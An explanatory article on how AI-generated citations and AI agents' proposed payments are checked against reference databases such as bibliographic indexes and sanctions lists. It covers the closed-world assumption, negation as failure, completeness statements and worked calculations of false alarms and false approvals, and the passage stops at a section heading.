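# Missing and outdated records when AI outputs are checked against reference databases

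## How an AI output is checked against a reference database

AI systems produce factual claims, citations and proposed actions that people often cannot judge from the wording alone. A common safeguard is to look them up. A program extracts an item from the output, searches for it in a database of known facts, existing works, approved items or barred items, and then passes the output, blocks it or sends it to a person for review. The database, list or rule set used for the check is the reference store. Its coverage is the share of relevant items it holds.

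Crossref, the non-profit with which publishers register scholarly works, acknowledges in *The myth of perfect metadata matching* that no real dataset is fully accurate, complete or current. So some database searches for valid items return nothing, as do some searches for items the checker should stop, and the hard part is deciding what an empty result means.

### Why look things up at all

A written rule would cover cases that a list leaves out, but for many checks nobody can write one. *CheckIfExist* (Abbonato, 2026) points out that language models produce fake references with plausible authors, suitable journals and likely titles, so the wording of a reference does not show whether the paper exists. A person's name also does not show whether that person is under sanctions. Governments decide that person by person, and the only way to find out is to check their decisions.

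People know roughly what they want to forbid AI agents (AI systems that take actions such as sending payments or running commands) from doing, but they cannot state it exactly. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies of agent safety and called specification, or stating the rules exactly, the bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning. Rules that experts write by hand catch known hazards, such as a command that wipes a whole disk, but *AutoSpec* (2026) argues that these rules have to keep changing along with the agent. *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how Anthropic wants its AI models to behave, says that rules "often fail to anticipate every situation", but it still favors clear rules where errors are severe or where people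 would exploit any leeway.

A rule such as "Pay nobody on this list" is very clear, but it covers only the names on the list. The difficult judgement is in deciding which names to add, and people can do that one name at a time without having to state what the names have in common.

### One lookup, step by step

In one invented example, an AI system drafting a literature review cites "Okafor and Lindqvist (2019), Seasonal drift in low-cost river gauges, *Journal of Field Hydrology*", and a checker looks for the paper in a bibliographic index. In another, an AI agent that pays a company's invoices proposes a transfer to Abdurrahman Selmani, born on 14 March 1971, and a checker looks for him in a list of people under sanctions. The list has an entry for the same man, with the same date of birth, but spells his name Abd al-Rahman Salmani.

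The checker first extracts the item. For the citation, it has to find where the reference starts and stops, then split it into title, authors, journal, year and, if the model supplied one, the DOI, a permanent identifier for a published work. Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, used hand-written text patterns to do this for 17,443 citations from four language models, and kept any reference the patterns could not split as unresolved. A mistake in extraction makes the later steps unreliable. For example, if the pattern cuts the title off at "Seasonal drift in low", the checker will search for a work that does not exist. The payment is easier to extract if the agent's software records the recipient and the amount as separate fields. The payment checks in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), which can compare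 recipients with a registered list of allowed ones, depend on such records.

The next step is normalisation, which removes differences that carry no meaning. Abbonato's tool strips out LaTeX typesetting commands, converts everything to lower case and drops characters other than letters and digits, so "Low-Cost" and "low-cost" no longer count as different. Huyut (2026), in *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, tested the screening of synthetic bank customers against the UK and EU sanctions lists and normalised names in much the same way, using Turkish rules for lower case and replacing accented letters with plain ones. This is enough for the Okafor title but not for the payment, because "abdurrahman selmani" and "abd al rahman salmani" are different spellings of one Arabic name, and normalisation does not make them any more alike.

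The checker then queries the reference database. Crossref's *The anatomy of metadata matching* describes a matching strategy as taking an input and returning zero or more matched identifiers, sometimes with a confidence score between 0 and 1. Zhao and colleagues made up to three lookups per citation. They tried the DOI in Crossref if there was one, then searched by title in both Semantic Scholar (another large index of papers) and Crossref, taking up to five candidates from each title search.

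Sanctions screening looks for names similar to those on a list. OFAC, the US Treasury office that maintains the American lists, offers a search tool that compares characters, strings and sounds, according to OFAC's *How does Sanctions List Search work?* (2021). Huyut's main screen compared only spelling, and raised an alert when a customer's name scored at least 85 out of 100 against a name on the list. The two spellings of Selmani's name have no whole word in common, so their score depends on how many characters they share in the same order. They share 16, and the strings are 19 and 21 characters long, so the score is 2 × 16 / (19 + 21) = 0.80, or 80 out of 100. The screen would therefore raise no alert, and the payment would go out.

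If a looser search does bring up the Salmani entry, the checker must decide whether that entry and the item refer to the same real-world entity, a task that *OpenSanctions Pairs* (2026) calls entity matching. OFAC's *FAQ 5*, updated in September 2026, recommends comparing the whole list entry (aliases, date of birth, nationality, identity numbers, addresses) with everything known about the other party, and asking for more documents where necessary. If very little agrees, the match is probably not valid and the payment may proceed. Here the date of birth agrees, and under the bank policy in Huyut's test a transliteration variant counts as the same name, so the case goes to an investigator.

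For citations the comparison is usually a weighted sum. Zhao and colleagues scored each candidate as

s = 0.60t + 0.20a + 0.15y + 0.05v

where t is the similarity of the titles, a the overlap of the authors' surnames, v the similarity of the journal names, and y is 1 if the years agree, 0.5 if they are one year apart and 0 otherwise. Say the index holds the Okafor paper under the year 2020 with an abbreviated journal name, so that t and a are 1, y is 0.5 and v is 0.8. The score is 0.60 + 0.20 + 0.075 + 0.04 = 0.915. If the nearest candidate is instead a paper by other people with almost the same title (t = 0.9, a = 0, y = 1, v = 0.5), the score drops to 0.715. A candidate that shares only a few common words with the citation (t = 0.5, a = 0, y = 1, v = 0.4) gets 0.47.

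The last step is to label the citation, and systems do this differently. Zhao and colleagues label a citation Existing from 0.85 upwards, Unresolved from 0.60 to 0.85, and Fabricated below 0.60 or when the search returns no candidate. The three scores just computed would each get a different label. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) uses a single threshold of 80 out of 100 and classifies everything below it as hallucinated, which included 29,028 of its 69,557 citations. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) lists citations with no title match of 0.9 or better for people to check by hand. An empty search can therefore lead one system to label a citation fabricated and another to send it for manual checking. *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (2026) is more careful than most in saying that its labels "describe the outcome of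 the retrieval and matching procedure", which is a narrower claim than whether the paper exists.

### Supporting record, contradicting record, no match

Labels vary, but a lookup has only three possible results. It can find a supporting record, which agrees with the output, such as the index entry for the Okafor paper. It can find a contradicting record, which concerns the same item but conflicts with the output. If the model had given the Okafor citation a DOI that led to someone else's paper on coral, the DOI's record would contradict the citation. *CiteCheck* (2026) has a second model review such cases because its first-pass verifier sometimes gave too much weight to a matching link or identifier and missed a completely different title. The Salmani entry is also a contradicting record, because the agent proposes a payment that the entry bars.

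The remaining result is "no match", which means the lookup finds neither a supporting nor a contradicting record. This happens when the query returns nothing or when the comparison rejects every candidate, as it would if the only Salmani on the list had been born in 1938. Columbia University researchers distinguished between these results when they audited 126 million references in biomedical papers. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*, they counted a reference found under a different identifier as a reference error and one found in no database as fabricated.

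Not every store can produce all three results. Entries in a plain list of barred persons can only contradict a payment, so a checker that clears a payment after searching such a list always does so because it found no match.

### Allow-lists, deny-lists and two kinds of error

The *allowlist* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines an allow-list as "a documented list of specific elements that are allowed, per policy decision". NIST defines the opposite, a blocklist or deny-list, by replacing "allowed" with "blocked". A bibliographic index is an allow-list in a looser sense. Nobody approved the works in it, but it lists works that exist, and a checker treats a work's presence in it as a reason to pass the citation.

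What the checker does on a no match is its default rule. It can permit the output, refuse it, or escalate, which means passing the case to a slower and more reliable check, often a person. Leaving escalation aside for now, the checker can go wrong in two ways. A false alarm is an acceptable output that it flags or blocks. A false approval is a wrong or barred output that it passes. Which of them a gap in the store produces depends on the kind of list and on the default rule:

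| | Permit on a no match | Refuse on a no match |
|---|---|---|
| **Allow-list** (index of existing works) | Invented references pass along with real ones. A gap changes nothing, because absence from the index never stops a citation. | A gap causes a false alarm: the checker rejects the real Okafor paper because the index lacks it. |
| **Deny-list** (persons under sanctions) | A gap causes a false approval: the agent pays a barred person whom the list lacks. | The checker refuses every recipient, listed or not. A gap changes nothing, because no payment gets through. |

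The top-left and bottom-right cells describe checkers that hardly anyone would want. An allow-list is of little use unless absence counts against an item, and a deny-list that refuses everyone missing from it would refuse almost everyone. In the other two cells, a gap in a store of good items tends to cause false alarms, while a gap in a store of barred items tends to cause false approvals. False alarms are also more likely to be discovered, because someone whose real citation is rejected can object, while a barred person who has just received a payment has no reason to.

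The same reversal applies to how strictly the checker compares records. Crossref describes a general trade-off in matching, where strict criteria miss true matches and relaxed criteria accept wrong ones. Stricter matching causes more false alarms with the index but more false approvals with the sanctions list, as Selmani's 80 points against a threshold of 85 showed. Looser matching against the sanctions list causes more alerts about innocent people. OFAC's *I just received an interdiction "alert." What do I do?* warns that software will flag some transactions unrelated to OFAC's targets, and calls for human research when it does. The term "false positive" obscures the reversal because Crossref uses it for a wrong match, which could let an invented citation through, whereas banks use it for an alert about an innocent customer.

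### Four causes of a no match

The simplest cause of a no-match result is that the item does not exist. The model made up Okafor and Lindqvist's paper, so no index could contain it. With a deny-list, the equivalent cause is that no authority has barred the recipient. This is usually the case, and the no-match result is then correct.

A search can also fail because the item exists but its record was never entered. Abbonato notes that Crossref may lack preprints, regional journals and older publications. Specialised collections can be much less complete. Of the 18 materials that Sun and Peng (2026) picked in *MagTrace* to represent a wide range, only 8 had an entry in the main curated database of measured magnetic structures. Sanctions lists have gaps by design. OFAC's guidance mentions unlisted entities that are automatically blocked by law because blocked persons own half or more of them.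 If Selmani asked for payment to a firm that he wholly owns, a search for the firm's name could find nothing even though the payment would be unlawful.

A record may also be missing because it has not been entered yet. Crossref describes a case in which an article gets its DOI before a work it cites has one. The reference fails to match at first, then matches when Crossref processes its unmatched references again. In the payment example, a government might add Salmani to its list in the morning while the checker is still searching the previous night's copy.

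Finally, a failed lookup misses a record that is in the database, as in Selmani's case. Huyut's spelling-based screen found every listed person whose name appeared exactly as on the list, but only 69% of those whose Arabic-origin names were given in Turkish spellings. For citations, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) attributed 78.5% of its 939 unresolved references to syntax errors. In an older test, Crossref's *Reference matching for real this time*, the best method missed about one true match in twenty, commonly because of faulty records or noise in the reference text.

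The checker gets an empty result in all of these cases, but they call for different responses. A second index may hold a work that the first never entered, a repeat search next week may find a late record, and a search under another spelling may turn up Salmani, though no search will find a paper that nobody wrote. A checker that labels every missing reference as fabricated is applying the closed-world assumption, the rule that whatever the database does not state or imply is false. It therefore gives a real paper from a regional journal the same label as an invented one.

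## What a missing record means

The closed-world assumption works well in the databases it comes from, though it looks like a blunder when a checker applies it to citations. *On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977; published in book form in 1978) uses the example of an airline database that lists every flight and the cities it connects. Someone who finds no entry connecting Vancouver with Toulouse on Air Canada flight 103 concludes that the flight does not connect them. Nobody enters the routes a flight does not serve, because they far outnumber the routes it does.

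### The closed-world assumption

A ground atom is a single claim about named things, such as "Arden is an approved supplier". Write DB for the records in the store, and DB ⊢ A if the atom A follows from them. Reiter's rule adds to the store the set

N = { ¬A : A is a ground atom and DB ⊬ A }

and answers questions from DB and N together. In words, it adds the negation of every atom that the records do not imply.

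Suppose a checker vets an AI agent's payments to four firms, Arden, Birch, Cole and Dunn, against a store of five records:

1. Arden is an approved supplier.
2. Birch is an approved supplier.
3. Cole is a subsidiary of Arden.
4. Dunn has applied for approval.
5. Every subsidiary of Arden is an approved supplier.

Three properties and four firms give 12 ground atoms. Records 1 to 4 contain four of them, and records 3 and 5 together imply a fifth, that Cole is approved. The rule adds the negations of the other seven: Dunn is not approved; Arden, Birch and Dunn are not subsidiaries of Arden; and Arden, Birch and Cole have not applied for approval. If the agent proposes to pay Dunn, the checker treats "Dunn is an approved supplier" as false. Cole passes although no record lists it as approved, and a checker that only searched the list of approved names would wrongly treat Cole as unapproved.

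Some of the seven negations are doubtful even in a store this small. Arden and Birch presumably applied before anyone approved them, and the store doesn't keep old applications. Reiter said the rule assumes complete knowledge of the domain, and he thought this assumption was warranted in most applications. The survey *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) gives cases where it is reasonable, such as a company's own orders and employees, or university enrolment, which requires a formal sign-up. In these cases the organisation that keeps the records also creates the facts. A student is enrolled because the university registered the student. Scholarly papers are different because people can publish them without telling the index.

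The rule can also produce a contradiction. Suppose a clerk finds a half-legible approval letter and adds the record "Dunn or Emery is an approved supplier". The store implies neither that Dunn is approved nor that Emery is, so the rule adds that neither is approved. This contradicts the record, and in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, including the approval of every payee. Reiter proved that this cannot happen if the store starts out consistent and consists of Horn clauses, which assert at most one positive atom each. Plain facts and if-then rules with a single conclusion have this form, so ordinary allow-lists and deny-lists don't have this problem. Later versions of the rule avoid the contradiction by leaving the atoms in an unresolved "or" undecided.

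Reiter (1981), in *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Database Theory*, spelled out two further assumptions that usually come with the closed-world rule. Under the unique-name assumption, different names refer to different individuals. Under the domain-closure assumption, the individuals in the database are the only ones that exist. Both cause problems in the checks described in the previous section. The sanctions screen in effect treated "Abdurrahman Selmani" and "Abd al-Rahman Salmani" as two people, as the unique-name assumption requires. A checker that calls every unlisted paper fabricated relies on the index containing every paper that exists, which is the domain-closure assumption.

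### Negation as failure

Programs normally infer "not P" when every possible proof of P fails, rather than writing out all the negations. *Negation as Failure* (Clark, 1978) analyses this shortcut. To decide whether Dunn is approved, a program tries each way to prove it from the store. Dunn is not Arden or Birch, the two firms with approvals on record. The rule about subsidiaries does not apply either, because the only subsidiary on record is Cole. Every attempt fails, so the program concludes that Dunn is not approved.

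Clark showed that this shortcut yields only negations that follow from the "completed" database, in which each "if" becomes "if and only if". The textbook section *Complete Knowledge Assumption* gives the construction. If the only rules for an atom a are "a if b₁", "a if b₂" and so on up to "a if bₙ", the completion is

a ↔ b₁ ∨ b₂ ∨ … ∨ bₙ

and an atom with no rules at all is false. For the supplier store, the completion is that a firm is approved if and only if it is Arden, or it is Birch, or it is a subsidiary of Arden. That is a much stronger claim than the five records make, and whoever uses negation as failure is relying on it.

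A single failed search under one spelling does not meet the condition that every possible proof must fail, because it leaves other possible proofs untried. A search that never finishes does not meet it either. In the textbook's example, the store contains only the rule "p if p", so the program loops while looking for a proof, and a sound procedure should not conclude "not p" from that. A checker should therefore not count a time-out or an error message from the index as a no match.

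A conclusion from absence is also easy to overturn. Adding the record "Dunn is a subsidiary of Arden" makes Dunn an approved supplier, although the new record does not mention approval. Logicians call such reasoning non-monotonic, because adding knowledge can remove conclusions. In the textbook's longer example, a program infers that a resort is away from the beach because it has no information to the contrary. When told that the resort is on the beach, it drops that conclusion and infers that guests can swim there. It drops the swimming conclusion when told that the resort is on an enclosed bay near a big city, and restores it when told that the resort is in British Columbia.

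If a store contains only facts and plain if-then rules, adding records never removes a conclusion proved from it. A checker can therefore keep a pass based on a supporting record as long as records are only added. A later record could overturn a "no match" verdict, so the checker should save that verdict with the store's date and search again before reusing it.

The danger of negation as failure depends on the program's default when it finds nothing. *Modeling and Reasoning in Event Calculus using Goal-Directed Constraint Answer Set Programming* (2021) illustrates this with a bus at a railway crossing. One rule lets the bus cross if there is no evidence of a train, while the other lets it cross only if there is evidence of no train, for instance from track sensors. If the sensors fail and send nothing, the first rule still lets the bus cross. A checker that clears a payment because the name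 is not on the sanctions list follows the first rule.

Rules can distinguish between what is known to be false and what is merely not known to be true. In *On Strong and Default Negation in Logic Program Updates* (2014), a traveller crosses the tracks if there is evidence that no train is coming, waits if there is evidence that one is, and stops to listen if there is no evidence either way. One rule can also combine both kinds of negation. In *Hybrid MKNF with Classical Negation in the Rule Component* (2026), a runway counts as open if it is not known to be closed and is known to have no obstacles. The lack of a closure record is enough, perhaps because airports announce closures, but the lack of an obstacle record is not, since an obstacle may have gone unnoticed.

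### Unknown or false

Under the open-world assumption, a claim that is neither in the store nor implied by it is unknown. This avoids the errors of the closed-world rule but has a serious drawback, because a store of purely positive facts can then never justify a "no". Razniewski and colleagues use a small example store in which Marie Curie's only recorded citizenship is Polish, though she also held Russian and French citizenship. A program using the closed-world rule wrongly answers "no" when asked whether she was French and correctly answers "no" when asked whether she was Australian. Under the open-world rule both answers are "unknown", so the program avoids the mistake about her French citizenship but cannot rule out Australian citizenship.

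The local closed-world assumption is the compromise. It treats a missing fact as false only for the kinds of record that someone has declared complete. *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026), a set of test problems for language models, gives a deployment example. The question is whether a piece of software, Service F, may go into production. A rule allows this if a service passed its unit tests and has deployment approval. The record shows that Service F passed its tests but contains nothing about whether it has approval.

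Their procedure first applies the rules to the facts. If the claim follows, it is true, and if the store explicitly denies it, it is false. The assumption about missing records matters only if neither holds. The table applies this procedure to their question about deployment and to two related questions they don't pose. The row in which only approvals are complete is also an addition to their example.

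| Records declared complete | Does F have approval? | May F deploy? | Does F have an incident note? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (open world) | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| Approvals (local) | false | unknown | unknown |
| Approvals and deployment permissions (local) | false | false | unknown |
| All (closed world) | false | false | false |

The facts about Service F are the same in every row, so the answer to "May F deploy?" changes from unknown to false only because of what someone has declared about the records.

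The row where only the approvals are declared complete is the easiest to get wrong. F has no approval in that row but might still be allowed to deploy, because the rule in the store describes only one route into production. There could be another, such as an emergency procedure that nobody entered. To rule that out, someone has to declare the deployment permissions complete as well. The last column shows why a checker might prefer a local declaration to the full closed-world rule. A company may well know that its list of approvals is complete without knowing whether its engineers write up every incident.

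### Completeness statements

Such a declaration is called a completeness statement. Amihai Motro proposed declaring parts of a database complete in 1989, and Alon Levy studied in 1996 when such declarations guarantee a complete answer to a query. In the notation of Razniewski and colleagues, K is the store, Kⁱ is an ideal store with every true record, and σ is a selection such as "everyone Marie Curie advised". A completeness statement for σ is true if

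σ(K) = σ(Kⁱ)

so that selecting from the real store gives the same result as selecting from the ideal one. If the list of Curie's advisees is complete and Louis de Broglie is not on it, she did not advise him. Coverage is the same comparison as a fraction, |σ(K)| / |σ(Kⁱ)|. Someone who knows that Curie received 37 awards, and finds 2 in the store, knows that its coverage of her awards is 2/37, or about 5%, without knowing what the other 35 were.

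People already write completeness statements informally. The survey shows one on Wikipedia about Argentine Nobel laureates and one on IMDb about the cast of a film. *Query-driven Data Completeness Management* (2014) reports that descriptions of data sources have tended to give quantities instead, and proposes adding machine-readable completeness statements to them. A statement such as "every article in these journals since 2005" helps someone interpret a no match much more than the number of records in the index does.

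A question often draws on several kinds of record, so one completeness statement may not be enough. *Enabling Fine-grained RDF Data Completeness Assessment* (2016) sets out when a set of statements guarantees a complete answer. They do so if adding any facts that the statements allow to be missing from the store would leave the query's answer unchanged. In the paper's example, the query is for the members of a crew and their children. The answer is complete if the crew list is complete and so is the list of children for each person on it. If one crew member's list of children may be incomplete, the answer could be missing a child.

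Completeness statements also require a clear definition of what belongs in the list. Razniewski and colleagues point out that nobody could complete a list of Albert Einstein's hobbies, which included the violin and perhaps going for walks and eating chocolate. "Persons whom the US Treasury has sanctioned" is well defined, so a government can declare its list of them complete. "Commands that an AI agent should never run" is less clearly defined, much like Einstein's hobbies, so no one can honestly declare a deny-list of them complete.

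Most data has no completeness statements, so programs rely on assumptions. A common one, the partial completeness assumption, is that if a store has at least one value for some property of a thing, it has all of them. If it has none, the program treats the values as unknown. For example, if an index lists any authors for a paper, a checker counts a cited name missing from that list as an error. If the author field is empty, the checker can't use it to judge the cited names.

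This works well for properties with only one or a few values, such as place of birth, but less well for awards. The survey's example store lists Curie's Nobel Prize in Physics and her Franklin Medal but omits her Nobel Prize in Chemistry, so a program using the assumption would wrongly conclude that she didn't win it. Better guesses combine several signals, including whether the person is famous and whether the number of values has stopped changing between editions of the store. In the experiments that the survey reports, combined signals predicted completeness with F1 scores (a measure that accounts for both missed cases and wrong ones) of 90% to 100% for nine of ten properties, the exception being spouses. Even with scores this high, a checker that rejects outputs based on such guesses is likely to reject some correct ones.

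### When absence justifies a "no"

Even a true completeness statement is no use if it covers the wrong thing. Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026), in *When Absence Is Evidence*, turn this into a test. Let S(q) be the scope of the question and S(E) the scope that the evidence covers. If the evidence contains no support for a claim, the answer "no" is justified only if

- the evidence is complete for its own scope S(E), and
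- S(q) ⊆ S(E), meaning that this scope contains the scope of the question.

Otherwise the answer is "unknown".

Their example is the question of whether any paper at a conference called MLConf 2024, in any track, had "calibrated retrieval" in its title. The checker has a list of titles, none of which contains the phrase. The same titles can lead to different answers, depending on what the list is. If it is the top 20 results of a keyword search, the answer is unknown because the evidence is incomplete. If it is the official index of all the conference's titles, the answer is no. If it is the official index of the main track, the answer is unknown because such a paper could have appeared in another track.

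The main-track index can easily mislead, because it is complete for that track and will probably be labelled "official" and "complete", but it leaves out the rest of the conference. A list's coverage can also differ from the question in period, population or attribute. Last night's copy of a sanctions list may be complete up to last night, but it can't show whether a payee has been sanctioned since. A complete list of sanctioned people does not cover the firms they own. A complete index of the whole conference does justify a "no" about the main track, because it includes that track. Complete indexes of separate tracks can justify a "no" about the conference if together they cover every track.

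The question "Does this paper exist?" covers every paper ever written, and no index is complete for that scope, so a missing record in an index can never, by itself, justify the label "fabricated". But a citation usually gives details that can be checked against a narrower source. The Okafor citation in the previous section gave the *Journal of Field Hydrology* and the year 2019, and the journal's own table of contents for 2019 could well be complete. If it is complete and does not list the paper, the checker can say that the journal did not publish the paper that year, and so that the citation is wrong as written. The paper might still have appeared somewhere else, or in 2020, but the narrower conclusion is often all that the checker needs.

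The test also assumes that the search finds whatever the evidence contains. Min and colleagues could verify this for their examples made from real documents, because they looked for an exact phrase in a short text. The assumption is harder to meet when names have several spellings. Even a complete sanctions list would not have helped Huyut's screen with the Turkish spellings it missed.

### Two worlds with the same evidence

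If the test fails, no rule can work out from the evidence alone, without error, which unmatched claims are true. Li and Song (2026) proved this in *Grounding LLM Reasoning under Incomplete Graph Evidence* for knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between things, but the argument applies to any reference store.

An empty search result, R, can occur in two possible worlds. In World 1, Okafor and Lindqvist wrote their paper, but the index never recorded it. In World 2, a language model made the paper up. A deterministic rule h that keeps or rejects the claim based only on the question, R and the claim makes the same decision in both worlds, because its inputs are identical. Keeping the claim is wrong in World 2 and rejecting it is wrong in World 1, so no such rule is right in both.

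Choosing at random does not help. If the rule keeps the claim with probability p, it errs with probability 1 − p in World 1 and p in World 2. The two error rates add up to 1, so at least one of them is ½ or more. A bigger model does not help either if it has only the same evidence. A better search of the index can help, because it can change R. If the paper was in the index and the first search missed it, a second search can distinguish the two worlds.

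Li and Song allow exceptions where part of the set-up no longer holds. If someone has certified the relevant records as complete, World 1 is impossible, since a real paper would be in the index. If the checker can consult an outside authority, the evidence may differ between the worlds, since the journal's editor would confirm the paper in World 1 and deny it in the other. If the constraint is meant to enforce grammar or a safety policy, the checker is not deciding what is true, just as a company can refuse all payments to unlisted suppliers without claiming that every one of them is dishonest.

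The theorem rules out less in practice than the word "impossibility" suggests. It rules out a checker that uses one incomplete store to sort every unmatched claim into true and false without ever making a mistake, and few people expected to build one. It gives no information about how often each world occurs. If 95 of every 100 unmatched citations are invented, a checker that rejects them all is right 95 times, which is good enough for some purposes. Much of the conclusion is also already in the premise, because supposing that both worlds are possible means supposing that the store is incomplete in the way that matters. Li and Song call the result elementary.

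The theorem applies to checkers with only two labels, such as the single-threshold checker in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*. It doesn't cover a checker with an "unresolved" label, because that checker can decline to choose. Li and Song recommend using such a label, followed by abstention, a new search or verification. But the extra label only postpones the problem unless the next step brings in new evidence. A human reviewer who searches the same index in the same way and also finds nothing is no better able to resolve the case than the program was.

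Li and Song also propose letting a missing record lower a claim's probability without reducing it to zero. Each candidate answer gets a weight equal to the probability that the language model gave it, multiplied by e^(−λE), where E is the penalty for disagreeing with the evidence and λ is how strongly the evidence counts. Suppose a model gives one answer a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4, and the store supports only the second. With λ = 1 and a penalty of 1 for missing support, the first answer's weight falls to 0.6 × 0.37 = 0.22. After the two weights are rescaled to add up to 1, its probability is about 0.36, whereas a strict rule would have made it 0. The penalty should be larger where coverage is high, because a missing record is stronger evidence against an answer there. A true but unrecorded answer therefore keeps some probability, but the weights cannot show whether an answer lacks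 support because it is false or because the store is incomplete. Li and Song do not claim that the method always gives more accurate answers.

A strict rule rejects correct answers much more often when a claim needs several records. One of their examples is the question of when the team whose mascot is Lou Seal last won the World Series. Supporting the answer takes one link from the mascot to the San Francisco Giants and another from the Giants to their latest championship. A rule that keeps only fully supported answers can keep a correct answer only when the store has every link in a supporting chain. If there is one possible chain and each link has an independent 90% chance of being found, that happens 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time for two links and about 66% for four. Li and Song note that real gaps are rarely independent. If the store has no entry for the Giants, every question about the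 team fails.

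## How coverage gaps become false alarms and false approvals

A search comes back empty both when the index is missing a paper and when the paper never existed. These two explanations are rarely equally likely, and which is more likely depends on how complete the index is and how often the AI system makes up papers.

### The probability that an unmatched item is wrong

Let e be the share of references that are fabricated and c the store's coverage of real works. Assume for now that the lookup finds every record the store holds, and that a fabricated reference never matches anything. Every fabricated reference then comes back unmatched, and so does every real one that the store lacks. The real ones without a record make up (1 − e)(1 − c) of the total, so

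P(fabricated | no match) = e / (e + (1 − e)(1 − c))

Suppose an AI system produces 10,000 references, of which 50 (0.5%) are fabricated. An index with 98% coverage lacks 2% of the 9,950 real works, or 199. The checker therefore finds no match for 249 references, of which only 50 (20%) are fabricated. If it labels them all as fabricated, it is wrong four times out of five. With 99.9% coverage, the index lacks only about 10 of the real works, and the fabricated share of unmatched references rises to 83%.

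The same formula is easier to use as odds:

odds after a no match = e / (1 − e) × 1 / (1 − c)

If a reference has no match in the store, the odds that it is fabricated rise by a factor of 50 when the store covers 98% of real works, and by a factor of 1,000 when it covers 99.9%. Both are strong evidence, but the odds started at 1 to 199. When errors are rare, an unmatched reference is more likely to be fabricated than real only if the error rate is higher than the fraction of real works that the store lacks.

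The error rate in published papers is low. Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026), in *Phantom References*, put it below 1% of references at most of the computer science conferences they audited. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, compared the level of unmatched references with the level before language models were common, and estimated that by August 2025 fabrications made up 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, a biology preprint site, and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts working papers in social science and law. If a checker had 98% coverage on both sites, about 49% of its no-match results on SSRN would be fabrications, compared with 10% on bioRxiv.

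Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) come close to testing this directly in *GHOSTCITE*, where they ran one checker on two very different sets of citations. The checker flagged 2,530 of 2.2 million references from papers at eight conferences. Sixteen research assistants spent about a month checking the flagged references by hand and found that only 739, or 29.2%, were invalid. Another 1,301 were real papers, and 490 pointed to websites, code and other non-academic sources. When 13 language models wrote the citations, the checker labelled about half of them invalid, and 392 of a sample of 400 flagged citations were in fact invalid. The matching threshold was the same in both experiments. The main difference was that invalid citations were about 1,500 times as common in the models' raw output as in the conference papers.

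A checker's flags therefore become less reliable as the AI system it checks improves. A company might tune its checker on an older model's output, where nearly every flag is right. If it then switches to a model that seldom invents anything, most flags could be false alarms, even though the checker and the index haven't changed.

### Failed lookups and accidental matches

Real lookups break both of the assumptions made so far. Let f be the failed-lookup rate, the share of records in the store that the search misses, and let m be the share of fabricated references that match some record by accident. The checker now finds a real work with probability c(1 − f), and the formula becomes

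P(fabricated | no match) = e(1 − m) / (e(1 − m) + (1 − e)(1 − c(1 − f)))

The table applies this to the same 10,000 references, for a checker that rejects whatever it cannot match.

| Coverage | Failed lookups | Accidental matches | False alarms | False approvals | Fabricated share of no-match results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 0 | 0 | 199 | 0 | 20% |
| 99.9% | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 83% |
| 98% | 5% | 0 | 687 | 0 | 7% |
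| 99.9% | 5% | 0 | 507 | 0 | 9% |
| 98% | 0 | 10% | 199 | 5 | 18% |

Failed lookups cause more false alarms, and accidental matches cause more false approvals. A failed-lookup rate of 5%, roughly what Crossref found for the best method in its older test, also removes nearly all the benefit of a better index. With perfect matching, raising coverage from 98% to 99.9% raises the share of flagged references that are fabricated from 20% to 83%. When 5% of lookups fail, the same improvement raises that share only from 7% to 9%. Anyone running a checker with this problem should improve its search before paying for more records.

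Zhao, Wang and colleagues similarly found no match at first for 4.9% of their 111 million references. They reduced this to 2.33% by removing text that was not an academic reference, and then to 1.54% by extracting the titles again. Together, these steps eliminated about two-thirds of the no-match results without adding any records to the index.

Accidental matches are harder to count. Xu and colleagues checked 400 references that their tool had passed and found no invalid ones, but at 95% confidence this result is compatible with an error rate of up to about 0.75%. At that rate, more than 16,000 of the references they passed would be invalid, over 20 times as many as they caught.

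Accidental matches may also be becoming more common. Zhao, Wang and colleagues found a growing number of entries in Google Scholar that exist only because other papers cite them. Their method accepts a reference if several papers have cited the same title, so it would accept a made-up reference that enough papers had cited. Xu and colleagues found 16 papers that cited AugMix, a real paper on image classifiers, under the same wrong title, and Google Scholar listed 220 citations to that title. They traced the error to a website's "cite" button. A title made up by a language model could also acquire a record through repeated citation.

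### The same calculation for a deny-list

For a deny-list, let b be the share of payments that go to barred recipients and c the share of those recipients whom the list contains. If the checker permits every payment without a match and the search never fails, then

share of payments that are false approvals = b(1 − c)

If 50 of 10,000 payments are to barred recipients and the list covers 98% of those recipients, one barred recipient gets paid. That is one mistake among 9,951 cleared payments, so more than 99.98% of clearances are correct. But with an empty list, 99.5% of clearances would still be correct, because so few recipients are barred. To judge its list, a company therefore has to measure the share of barred recipients the list catches.

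When the list names barred recipients, a failed lookup causes a false approval, and the share becomes b(1 − c(1 − f)). Huyut's spelling-based screen missed 31% of Arabic-origin names in Turkish spellings. If all 50 barred recipients had such names and the checker missed them at that rate, about 16 would be paid instead of one. An accidental match causes a false alarm. If 1% of the 9,950 permitted recipients resemble someone on the list, the checker stops payments to about 100 of them.

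Citation checkers can also use deny-lists, for instance to catch retracted papers. *(Non-)retracted academic papers in OpenAlex* (2024) notes that many databases mark retractions inconsistently. A checker that relies on one index's markings could therefore approve a retracted paper that the index hasn't marked.

### Gaps are not random

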